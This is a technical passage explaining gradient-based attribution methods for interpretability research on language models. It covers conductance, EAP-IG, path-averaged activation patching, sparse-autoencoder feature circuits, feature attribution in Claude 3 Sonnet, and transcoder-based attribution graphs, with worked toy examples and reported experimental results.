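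In the formulas below, e′ and e are the embeddings (the initial token vectors) of the corrupted and clean prompts. For α between 0 and 1, a(α) is the value of the activation being scored when the model runs on the blend e′ + α(e − e′), and g(α) is the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation on the same run.

### Conductance

The earliest of the three predates attribution patching by several years. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, started from the integrated gradients of the inputs, which two of them had helped to invent, and used the chain rule to split each input's score among the hidden neurons that its influence passes through. A neuron's conductance is the total that flows through it:

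$$\text{Cond}_a = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The derivatives are those at the point x′ + α(x − x′). Computing this directly was slow, and the team limited one of its experiments to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then showed that the formula equals a path integral over the hidden layer itself. Summing over the inputs simply gives the rate at which the neuron's value changes along the path:

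$$\text{Cond}_a = \int_0^1 g(\alpha)\cdot\frac{da}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{N} g\!\left(\tfrac{k}{N}\right)\cdot\left[a\!\left(\tfrac{k}{N}\right)-a\!\left(\tfrac{k-1}{N}\right)\right]$$

Each gradient is multiplied by the distance that the activation moves in that step.

Conductance satisfies the completeness axiom within a layer, meaning that the scores of the layer's neurons add up to the total change in the output. The proof uses the chain rule, so it requires every path from input to output to pass through the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past the heads and MLPs. The conductances of one layer's heads therefore add up to the total only if the conductance of the stream that bypasses them is included.

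Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception, an image classifier. They removed high-scoring filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image) one at a time and measured how much the predicted label's score fell. Conductance correlated with these drops at 0.79, but the gradient times the activation correlated more strongly, at 0.92. Dhamdhere and colleagues attributed this result to the test itself, since removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient.

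Activation patching measures the effect of changing one component while the rest of the run stays the same, so for circuit research this effect is more than an artefact. Conductance is instead meant to divide the total change among components.

Conductance was better than gradient times activation for choosing a new classifier's filters. Across four sets of five image labels, classifiers built on the top five filters reached 69 per cent accuracy with conductance and 57 per cent with gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the figures were 88 and 84 per cent. Removing filters in order of conductance, highest first, changed the network's prediction after an average of only 3.7 filters per image.

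A related measure, internal influence, averages the gradient along the same path but doesn't multiply it by the activation's change, so it can get the sign wrong. If a neuron computes −x and the output equals the neuron's value, moving x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. Internal influence scores the neuron +1, while conductance scores it −1.

Conductance remained in use outside circuit research. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applied it, under the name Neuron Integrated Gradients, to a model that reads a search query and a document together and scores how well they match.

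### EAP-IG and the path through the inputs

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) noticed that edge attribution patching (EAP) is essentially gradient times input with a baseline, applied to the edges of a circuit instead of to words. Integrated gradients had already fixed the problem of vanishing gradients for inputs, so they applied the same fix to edges and called the result EAP-IG.

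Take an edge from node u to node v, where u's output is z on the clean prompt and z′ on the corrupted one. EAP-IG runs the model on N blends of the two prompts, averages the gradient at v's input, and multiplies by the whole difference in u's output:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\partial\, m\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{N}(e-e')\big)}{\partial\,(\text{input of } v)}$$

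For a single component, EAP-IG computes Δa times the average of g(α). Here Δa is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted values, and g(α) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the component at point α on the path between the two inputs. Δa is also the component's average rate of change along that path, so the score is a product of two averages. Conductance instead multiplies the gradient by the rate of change at each point and then averages the results. Both methods interpolate the input, so one set of runs gives the gradients for every component in the model.

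With blended inputs, the metric can also be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which fails with plain EAP. The model's predictions on a blended input differ from those on the clean prompt, so the gradient is generally not zero. The last of the N runs uses the clean prompt itself, where the gradient is zero, so with five steps only four gradients contribute.

The blends are not real prompts. For example, no word has an embedding halfway between those of "key" and "keys", and the model may behave differently at that point than on any input it was trained on.

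### Moving the activation itself

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, kept the prompt fixed and interpolated the activation. Starting from a clean run, they overwrote the activation with values between its corrupted and clean ones, and averaged the gradients at those points:

$$\text{score}(a) = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\nabla_a m\,\Big|_{\,a \,=\, a_{\text{corr}} + \frac{k}{N}(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})}$$

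(The paper subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses the sign, and its printed formula omits the factor 1/N.) Here only the activation and whatever depends on it change, so the score approaches the exact patch effect as N grows.

For a single component, an exact patch takes less compute than the path average, just as it takes less than the curvature corrections. The path average is worthwhile only if many components share the passes. Marks and colleagues, who wanted scores for thousands of learned features, pointed out that components that do not depend on each other, such as all those in one attention layer, can be processed in parallel. The compute required therefore grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model rather than with the number of components.

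Sharing the passes changes what the scores mean, because when all the activations in a layer move together, the gradient for one depends on how far the others have moved. The scores then sum to the effect of patching the whole layer. A component's score matches the effect of patching it alone only if it does not interact with the layer's other components later in the model.

### One metric, several answers

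A small example shows how much these definitions can differ. The input x is 0 on the corrupted run and 1 on the clean run. Two components compute y = x and z = x², and the metric is their product, m = yz, so it rises from 0 to 1.

The gradient of m with respect to y is z, and the gradient with respect to z is y. Along the input path, y equals α and z equals α².

- Conductance gives y the integral of α², which is 1/3. For z it multiplies the gradient α by z's rate of change, 2α, and the integral of 2α² is 2/3.
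- The EAP-IG form also gives y 1/3. For z it multiplies the average gradient, 1/2, by the total change of 1, which gives 1/2.
- Moving y alone, with z at its clean value of 1, gives a constant gradient of 1 and a score of 1. Moving z alone gives 1 as well.
- Moving both activations along straight lines in the same passes gives average gradients of 1/2, and each component scores 1/2.

| Score | y | z | Sum |
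|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| EAP-IG form | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Activation path, one component at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Activation path, both together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Exact patch of one component in the clean run | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Conductance and the shared activation path each give attributions that sum to the total change of 1. Interpolating one activation at a time gives attributions that match the exact patches, because setting either factor to zero makes the product zero. Attributions from the EAP-IG form neither sum to 1 nor match the exact patches.

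The scores differ because y and z interact, and each definition divides credit for their joint effect differently. Saturation is not the cause, since m is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, and plain attribution patching from the clean run therefore also gives 1 and 1. The direction of patching also matters. In the corrupted run both factors are zero, so restoring either one alone leaves m unchanged, and the exact patch and the one-at-a-time score are both 0.

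### Whether the misspecified path changes the ranking

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the three versions in an appendix to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They call conductance "arguably the most principled application of IG to internals" and regret that recent benchmarks do not use it. They consider EAP-IG nearly the same technique, apparently developed independently, but say its path integral is "misspecified" because it ignores that an activation can change by different amounts at different steps. They accept it as a reasonable approximation when these changes are roughly equal. They say the version used by Marks and colleagues treats the activation as if it were an input.

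The example supports the first criticism. Most of z's movement comes late on the path, when y is large and the metric is most sensitive to z. EAP-IG weights all the gradients equally, including the early ones, where z hardly moves. The missing amount is the covariance, along the path, between the gradient and the activation's rate of change. This is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 for z and zero for y, which moves at constant speed.

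(One of the appendix's own formulas for conductance hides this difference, because it draws the activation's path as a straight line. On that formula, conductance and EAP-IG would be identical. The sum printed directly below it uses the activation's actual steps and is correct.)

A circuit search needs only the order of the scores, and in the example conductance and EAP-IG both rank z above y. Their rankings differ if we add a third component, w = x, and change the metric to yz + 0.6w. Every method gives w a score of 0.6. Conductance ranks z first with 0.67, but EAP-IG ranks w first because it gives z only 0.5. Exact patching in the clean run also ranks z above w, since z's effect is 1.

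But conductance can also mispredict the effect of patching. Suppose a component b equals 4x(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and the metric is b × y, with y = x as before. Patching b changes nothing, because its value is the same on the clean and corrupted runs. EAP-IG multiplies by the difference between those values, which is zero, so it correctly gives b a score of 0. Conductance gives b a score of −2/3, because the metric is more sensitive to b while b is falling than while it is rising. Both methods give y a score of 2/3, although patching y has no effect either.

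So "misspecified" is a fair description if the aim is to divide the total change exactly. Hanna and colleagues instead wanted to approximate activation patching with less compute and find circuits that work, and a correct path integral does not guarantee a better ranking for that purpose. Only experiments can show how often such reversals happen in real models. Arora and colleagues compare the EAP-IG form with activation-path interpolation on a public benchmark, but they do not report results for conductance.

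### The 2024 tests of EAP-IG

The original experiments used GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges between its components. Hanna and colleagues tested whether each method's circuits were faithful, meaning that the model behaves the same when everything outside the circuit takes its corrupted value. They scaled faithfulness so that 1 matches the model's behaviour on the clean run and 0 matches its behaviour on the corrupted run.

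To build a circuit, they started at the output and repeatedly added the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. They compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching of every edge on six tasks. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all of them, but the size of the advantage varied a lot:

- On indirect object identification, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, and circuits from exact patches quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG did not fall short in this way when it used the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the logit difference.
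- On a task about gendered pronouns after the names of professions, both gradient methods did slightly worse than exact patching in circuits of up to 500 edges, but still passed 0.8.
- On the greater-than task, EAP-IG was ahead of EAP by about 0.1 for small circuits. When the model had to name the country of a given capital, it was ahead by at least 0.2 at every size.
- On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges.
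- On naming the category of an object, such as "gems" for diamonds, EAP-IG with the Kullback–Leibler divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, when EAP was only halfway there.

EAP failed on subject–verb agreement because it missed the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, which the model needs. Many of the heads it selected also had no incoming edges in the circuit, so the final clean-up removed them. At 100 and 200 edges, this left an empty circuit. Nanda had already found that linear estimates are unreliable for the first MLP. Marks and colleagues also report that plain attribution patching underestimates effects there and in the early residual stream, and that their path average is much more accurate.

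High faithfulness can be misleading. On the category task, the EAP-IG circuit was more faithful than any circuit built from exact patches. Hanna and colleagues warn that it may have reached this score by leaving out heads that work against the right answer, even though those heads are part of the model's behaviour.

The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG outperforms EAP because its scores are closer to the exact patch effects. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact ones on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. Yet EAP-IG's average error was not consistently smaller, and the two methods' errors differed by a tiny amount relative to their size. EAP agreed with exact patching better over the complete ranking of edges, while EAP-IG agreed better only among roughly the top 50. Hanna and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG scores a few critical edges correctly, which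 matters more for faithfulness than the order of thousands of edges that do almost nothing.

A comparison of different ways of averaging gives the most direct evidence on whether the details of the path matter for finding circuits. The activation-path version of Marks and colleagues did about as well as EAP-IG. A version from the circuit-finding library AutoCircuit, which interpolates all the nodes at once, did worse on every task except indirect object identification.

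The simplest alternative averaged the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts, with no intermediate points, and EAP-IG beat it only on subject–verb agreement. Two end points are often enough for a smooth curve. For example, as a goes from 0 to 1, the slope of 3a − a² falls from 3 to 1, and the average of those two slopes, 2, is exactly the true effect. The same holds for any quadratic. If averaging two gradients produces circuits almost as good as EAP-IG's, the unequal steps that Arora and colleagues point out probably mattered little on these tasks. However, none of these comparisons included conductance.

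### Steps and cost

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG with 2 to 50 steps on three of the tasks. With two steps, it found an unfaithful circuit for the greater-than task. With three or more, the circuits were about equally faithful, and the team chose five to be safe. The 2017 experiments on inputs usually needed at least 20 steps.

Hanna and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that a clean and a corrupted prompt produce similar activations, unlike a photograph and a black image, so the path between them is short. The second is that finding a good circuit may not require an accurate integral. The toy example illustrates the second reason. With five steps, the EAP-IG form gives y a score of 0.44 instead of 1/3 and z a score of 0.60 instead of 1/2, but it still correctly ranks z above y. Both scores are too high because the sum includes the clean end of the path and leaves out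 the corrupted end.

With few steps, the choice of end point can matter. In the 2024 formula, a single step uses the gradient on the clean prompt, which reproduces EAP. Arora and colleagues note that single-step EAP-IG in the benchmark they used takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt instead. Two papers that report the same small number of steps may therefore use different gradients.

EAP-IG takes about as much computation as 16 forward passes per prompt pair with five steps, and about 31 with ten, compared with four for EAP. Exact patching of every edge in GPT-2 small takes more than 32,000 forward passes. When Hanna and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, measuring the finished circuits' faithfulness was the slowest part. They left out exact patching because it required too much computation. EAP-IG again outperformed EAP wherever there was a clear difference.

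Interpolating activations takes much more computation because it has to be done one layer at a time. Marks and colleagues used ten steps and scored the embeddings and each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. A model with 12 layers, such as GPT-2 small, has 37 of these sets of activations, so ten steps take 370 forward and backward passes per prompt pair. That is more computation than patching each of the model's 144 heads and 12 MLPs exactly, across all positions at once. The method makes sense for learned features, which are far too numerous to patch one by one. Hanna and Mueller (2024) used it this way on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, with zero as the replacement value.

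In 2026 path averaging was still a standard baseline, with similar numbers of steps. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes for the activation-path version on Llama 3.1 8B, and ten steps for the EAP-IG form to score edges between neurons. They found the averages compute-intensive and imprecise, and preferred a method based on layer-wise relevance propagation that needs one backward pass. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, compared EAP and its variants with a method that requires no corrupted prompts. They object that such prompts take effort to design and that the design can affect which circuit a researcher finds. Adding steps cannot remove this effect, because the corrupted prompt determines where the path starts.

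Some newer research uses the scores of all edges rather than a short list. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) defines a "soft circuit" as a score for every edge, equal to the change in the model's performance when that edge is ablated. Sun computed soft circuits for Gemma-2-2B, which has more than 79,000 edges, on 64 kinds of addition problem, and compared them by the rank correlation of their scores. Sun lists EAP-IG among the approximations researchers have developed because exact circuit search is intractable. EAP-IG's success on the top 50 edges would be little help in comparing complete rankings, and Hanna and colleagues' results suggest that plain EAP could be the better choice for that purpose.

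## Attribution scores for sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers can check a circuit of attention heads with exact patches. Learned features are easier to interpret than heads or neurons, but there are far more of them. For Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model, Marks and colleagues trained one SAE on the embeddings and one each on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. These 19 SAEs have 32,768 features each, or about 620,000 in total at every token position.

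Most features are inactive on both prompts, so patching them does nothing. But the averages that Marks and colleagues report add up to about 1,860 active features per token. Patching each of these separately takes more than 18,000 forward passes for a ten-token sentence, and researchers usually average over many sentences to find a circuit. Patching the connections between features would take many more passes, since each active feature can affect hundreds of others in later layers.

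### The chain-rule score

Adding the SAE's error ε to the constant b and the weighted directions fⱼdⱼ gives the activation a exactly:

$$a = b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j + \varepsilon$$

If one coefficient fⱼ rises slightly and everything else on the right stays fixed, the activation moves along dⱼ by the same amount. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the metric m with respect to that coefficient:

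$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j} = d_j\cdot\nabla_a m$$

The score multiplies this gradient by the change in the coefficient:

$$\text{score}_j = \Delta f_j\,\big(d_j\cdot\nabla_a m\big)$$

If a feature's coefficient falls from 3 to 0 and the dot product of its direction with the gradient ∇m is 0.4, the score, which is the predicted change in the metric m, is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2. One backward pass gives ∇m at the activation, and multiplying it by the matrix of feature directions gives the dot products for the whole dictionary.

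These scores divide up the attribution patching score of the whole activation. The constant b does not change between runs, so

$$\sum_j \Delta f_j\,(d_j\cdot\nabla_a m) + \Delta\varepsilon\cdot\nabla_a m = \Delta a\cdot\nabla_a m$$

The right-hand side does not involve the dictionary, so a different SAE would have the same total but divide it differently among its features and its error. Similarly, different attribution methods can satisfy the completeness axiom and still disagree about individual inputs.

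The change in a feature's coefficient depends on the baseline. Marks and colleagues use the coefficient on a corrupted prompt as the baseline if they have such a prompt, and zero otherwise. Zero is arbitrary for a head or neuron, but Hanna and Mueller consider it a principled baseline for a learned feature, because the coefficient is non-zero only when the feature moves part of the activation away from its mean.

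The two baselines can give very different scores. If the feature in the example has a coefficient of 3 on both the clean and the corrupted prompt, its score is 0 with the corrupted baseline and −1.2 with the zero baseline. The zero baseline does not need a second prompt, but its scores include effects that a well-chosen pair of prompts would cancel.

### Building a sparse feature circuit

*Sparse Feature Circuits*, which Marks and colleagues released in 2024 and published in 2025, uses these scores to build a circuit of learned features:

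1. Run the model and overwrite each activation that has an SAE with its decomposition, b + Σ fⱼdⱼ + ε. The value is the same as before, so the output does not change, but the coefficients and the error are now variables in the computation and have gradients of their own.
2. Treat each feature at each token position as a node, and each error vector as one more node.
3. Score every node, average the scores over the examples, and keep the nodes whose absolute score exceeds a threshold. The main experiments use path-averaged gradients.
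4. Score the edges between the remaining nodes, and keep those above a second threshold. For the circuits on subject–verb agreement, this was a tenth of the first.

The error is the activation minus the SAE's reconstruction of it. If the gradient could flow through this subtraction, raising a feature's coefficient would change the reconstruction and the error by amounts that cancel, so every feature would get a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues therefore hold the error constant. Doing so would also block the gradient from reaching earlier layers, so they manually copy the gradient past the SAE.

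Keeping the error as a node lets the graph account for the whole activation. According to the paper's tables, the SAEs left between 1 and 17 per cent of the variance unexplained, and replacing any one activation with its reconstruction made the model's predictions worse. An error node also shows how much of an effect passes through the part of the activation that no feature describes, but it is a vector of 512 numbers that nobody has interpreted.

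An edge's score is the product of three quantities. Suppose an early feature u falls by 3, each unit of u raises a later feature d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises the metric by 0.8. The edge from u to d then scores −3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = −1.2. If u and d are in the residual stream of successive layers, some of that 0.5 may pass through attention or MLP features in between, and those features have their own edges. If those paths account for 0.2 of the 0.5, Marks and colleagues subtract that 0.2, and the direct edge scores −3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.72.

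When all the sentences follow one template, the method treats the same feature at two positions as two nodes. For ordinary text, where positions have no fixed role, it sums each feature's scores over all positions before averaging.

### Subject–verb agreement

Marks and colleagues first tested the method on four kinds of sentence in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb. In one kind, a clause containing another noun separates the subject from the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does", not "do". The two prompts in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

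"Sparse Feature Circuits" measures a circuit's faithfulness on new sentences by replacing every node outside the circuit with its average value. It does this only from the third layer on, because features in the first two layers tend to respond to particular words, which may not appear in the new sentences. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's behaviour, while a circuit of neurons built in the same way needed about 1,500 to account for half.

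This comparison gives the learned features an advantage, because feature circuits also contain error nodes, each of which is a whole vector. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The test of circuit completeness is less open to this objection. Ablating just a few nodes of a feature circuit destroyed the model's performance even when all the errors stayed in place, whereas the same damage required ablating hundreds of neurons.

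To see whether people could understand such a circuit, the team labelled one by hand for sentences like the one about the athlete. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start of the intervening clause. At the end of the clause, attention features carry forward information about the subject, and later features promote the matching verb form. Over 85 per cent of the features also appear in the circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", so the model seems to handle the two constructions similarly.

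The labelled circuit has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it explains about a fifth of the behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that fewer than 100 nodes are enough to explain most of it, unless that claim describes an average over the four kinds of sentence.

Hanna and Mueller had a similar problem when they applied the method to sentences that mislead the reader about their structure. After "The guitarist knew the song", for example, the sentence could end or continue with "was too long". Their circuit for this type had 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20. For a second type, a circuit of 65 features had a faithfulness of 3.48, so its effect on the metric was more than three times the full model's. This can happen when a circuit leaves out features that push the metric in the opposite direction. Reaching a faithfulness close to 1 took many hundreds of features in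 Pythia-70M and more than 1,000 in Gemma-2-2B, too many to label comfortably by hand.

### Removing a gender signal from a classifier

The second experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* tests whether a feature circuit is useful for changing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

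The team used a baseline of zero to build a circuit of 67 features for the classifier's decisions. Many of these features detected gendered pronouns or names. The team looked at the text on which each feature was active and the words it promoted, judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, and ablated them. In a final, optional step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with those features still ablated.

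The table gives accuracy on the test data in per cent. A classifier that ignores gender should be about 50 per cent accurate at predicting it. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features ablated by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
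| 55 features ablated using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons ablated using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

After ablation and retraining, the classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, even though the method used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Choosing features by human judgement worked as well overall as choosing those with the largest effect on gender predictions in balanced data, and better for the worst-performing group. The team also tried choosing neurons by human judgement, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

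The gradient scores reduced hundreds of thousands of features to a list short enough to read. The experiment does not show that this required gradients, because it did not test a simpler way of selecting features, such as by how active they are. Gender is also unusually easy to recognise in a list of features, and a bias without obvious vocabulary could be much harder for a person to spot.

Raters found the selected features easier to interpret than neurons. On average, they scored random neurons at 33 out of 100, random features at 53, the top features for one of the agreement tasks at 62, and the top features for the biographies at 82. The raters were machine learning researchers from an online group interested in AI alignment, so other people might give different scores.

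### Causes with little effect on the output

Marks and colleagues also automated the method. They clustered passages of text by the model's internal state and built circuits for thousands of clusters. In one cluster, the model continues numbered lists, for example by predicting "4" after items 1 to 3. The circuit included an attention feature that promotes the next number in a sequence, but this feature had no incoming edges, so the circuit did not show how the model computes the feature.

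Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, reran the method using that feature's activation as the metric instead of the model's output. In the new circuit, features for particular numbers fed into features for lists of numbers, which fed into features for increasing sequences. The original circuit was missing part of this chain because it included only nodes with a large enough effect on the output.

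A node can affect an important feature while having little effect on the output. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who ducks to avoid a falling boulder. The boulder makes the hiker duck, which saves the hiker's life, but the boulder does not save the hiker, who would have survived without it. Similarly, a feature in a network can raise the output along one path and lower it along another, so the two effects largely cancel. Keeping every local cause would solve the problem but make the circuit unreadable. Mueller's new circuit already included features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the particular texts in the cluster more than how the model counts.

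### Feature attributions in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the same kind of score on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model then in commercial use. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. A feature's score is its coefficient times the dot product of its direction with the gradient of the difference between two logits. They describe this as attribution patching with a baseline of zero. The score has the opposite sign to the predicted effect of removing the feature, so the earlier example would score +1.2.

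"Scaling Monosemanticity" includes a prompt whose correct completion is the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The metric is the logit of "Sacramento", the right answer, minus that of "Albany". The same five features have the largest effects when ablated and the highest attribution scores. They correspond to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, and they look like the intermediate steps a person would use to reach the answer.

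These features are hard to find by ranking features by activation, because the Lakers feature is only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th. When the researchers asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the Kobe Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. This is evidence that the scores depend on the question and don't just pick out anything related to Bryant.

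Templeton and colleagues checked the scores by ablating each active feature separately at each position. This was feasible because they studied a single layer, in which fewer than 300 features were active per token on average. Across this prompt and another about a man who wants to be alone, the correlation with ablation effects was 0.81 for attribution scores and 0.12 for activations. On the Bryant prompt, the ten features with the largest ablation effects included eight of the ten with the highest attribution scores, but only three of the ten most active.

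This is good evidence that gradients are better than activity for shortlisting features, but it comes from two prompts and one layer, and a correlation does not show whether the estimates are the right size. Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the top features mostly represented the input or the coming output and revealed no interesting intermediate steps. The researchers suspect that the relevant computation for those prompts happens before or after the middle layer.

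They also used attribution to look for features behind the model's refusals of harmful requests. They usually ran attribution first and then ablated only the features it identified, as Nanda proposed for attention heads.

### What the scores inherit from the dictionary

Researchers create the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by training it, and the features depend on the SAE's size, the training text and the penalty on active features. In a saliency map, a heatmap of attribution scores, the scored units are pixels, which are the same for everyone who studies the image. Because SAE features depend on how the SAE was trained, a gradient score can be accurate for a feature that poorly describes what the model represents.

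Some concepts have no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion working features. Attribution assigns a missing concept's effect on the metric to the error term or to a combination of other features. For example, a feature for large cities and one for New York state could together represent New York City, and a reader could not tell this from either score.

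The SAEs for Claude explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, leaving up to 35 per cent in the error. The error can also matter more than its size suggests, because its score depends on its dot product with the gradient. A small error in a direction the metric is sensitive to can have a larger effect than a large feature. A ranked list of features does not show this unless it includes the error.

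Features in a small dictionary often split into more specific ones in a larger dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If the single feature scored −1.2 on every prompt about the city, and each of the eleven scored −1.2 on a different eleventh of those prompts and zero on the rest, each of the eleven would average about −0.11. In magnitude, that is barely above the threshold of 0.1 that Marks and colleagues often used. With a slightly finer split, all the features would drop out of the circuit, even though the model had not changed.

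A specific feature can also absorb a general one, because the SAE's penalty grows with the sum of the active coefficients. Suppose the activation for a text about San Francisco combines a "San Francisco" direction and a "California" direction at right angles, each with a coefficient of 1. Using a separate feature for each direction gives a penalty proportional to 2. A single feature pointing along their sum gives the same reconstruction with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. The SAE can therefore learn a San Francisco feature that includes the California direction, and leave the California feature inactive on such texts. The California feature then gets an attribution score of zero, even if later layers use the information that the city is in California.

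Different training runs can produce different features. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart among the nearby features of the smallest. The training objective also does not guarantee that two SAEs of the same size will learn the same dictionary from different random initial weights. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the objective is only a proxy for interpretability and that they know of no principled way to balance accurate reconstruction against sparsity.

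Finer-grained units do not necessarily give better circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent (using the same parts across examples of one task) and specific (using different parts for different tasks). Circuits of heads and whole MLPs were consistent but not specific, while circuits of neurons were specific but not consistent. Their preliminary evidence suggests that circuits of learned features do not solve the problem. Neurons also need no dictionary, and Arora and colleagues argue that circuits of neurons can be as sparse as circuits of SAE features.

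## Attribution graphs built from a linearised model

A learned feature in one layer usually affects a learned feature in a later layer through at least one MLP. The gradient between the two then passes through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so it applies to one prompt and may be accurate only for small changes. Researchers can average such gradients along a path, or they can replace the MLPs and hold some other operations constant. The second approach makes the direct effect of one feature on another exactly linear, so a single gradient measures it.

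### Transcoders and the first linear graphs

A transcoder replaces each MLP. Like an SAE, it has many learned features, few of which are active at once, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each feature has an encoder vector e and a decoder vector d. The dot product of e with the MLP's input gives the feature's pre-activation. If this is high enough, the feature is active, and the transcoder adds d, multiplied by the activation, to the residual stream.

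Since the residual stream is a running sum, an earlier feature i contributes a simple amount to the pre-activation of a later feature j at the same token:

$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) pointed out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that only zᵢ depends on the prompt. The dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it describes the connection on every prompt. For one feature in GPT-2 small, they multiplied the encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects mainly Polish surnames. They didn't need to look at any text on which the feature was active.

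Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each type from Pythia-410M without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

Attention and layer normalisation are still nonlinear. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention weights on the prompt as constants, tracing only the information that the heads move, and treat normalisation as multiplication by a constant. They acknowledge in a footnote that the resulting scores are the same as gradient times input, the older attribution method.

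In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) build a similar graph for GPT-2 small, with SAEs on the embeddings and attention outputs and transcoders in place of the MLPs. They score each node by its activation times the gradient of the chosen output. They prove that the scores of the graph's starting nodes add up to that output's value, which is the completeness axiom with a baseline of zero.

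The pruning method works during the backward pass. When a node's score falls below a threshold, the gradient stops there, so earlier nodes receive no attribution for effects that pass through that node. On 20 indirect object prompts, this recovered more of the model's output than pruning after the backward pass did.

Ge and colleagues also found a difference that circuits of attention heads had not shown. GPT-2 small uses the same heads whether the prompt begins "When John and Mary" or "When Mary and John", but it uses completely different features. The model relies on a feature for a name that follows "and" when "Mary" comes second, and on one for the text's likely main character when "Mary" comes first.

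### From a prompt to a graph

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues applied the approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, and to an 18-layer research model. They call the result an attribution graph.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. A feature that per-layer transcoders would have to repeat across layers can therefore appear once. On a prompt about capitals, the average path from the input tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with one transcoder per layer.

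Training transcoders takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 data-centre GPU for a transcoder with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version. Their own largest transcoders have 10 million features for the research model, with an average of 88 active per token, and 30 million for Haiku, with an average of 235.

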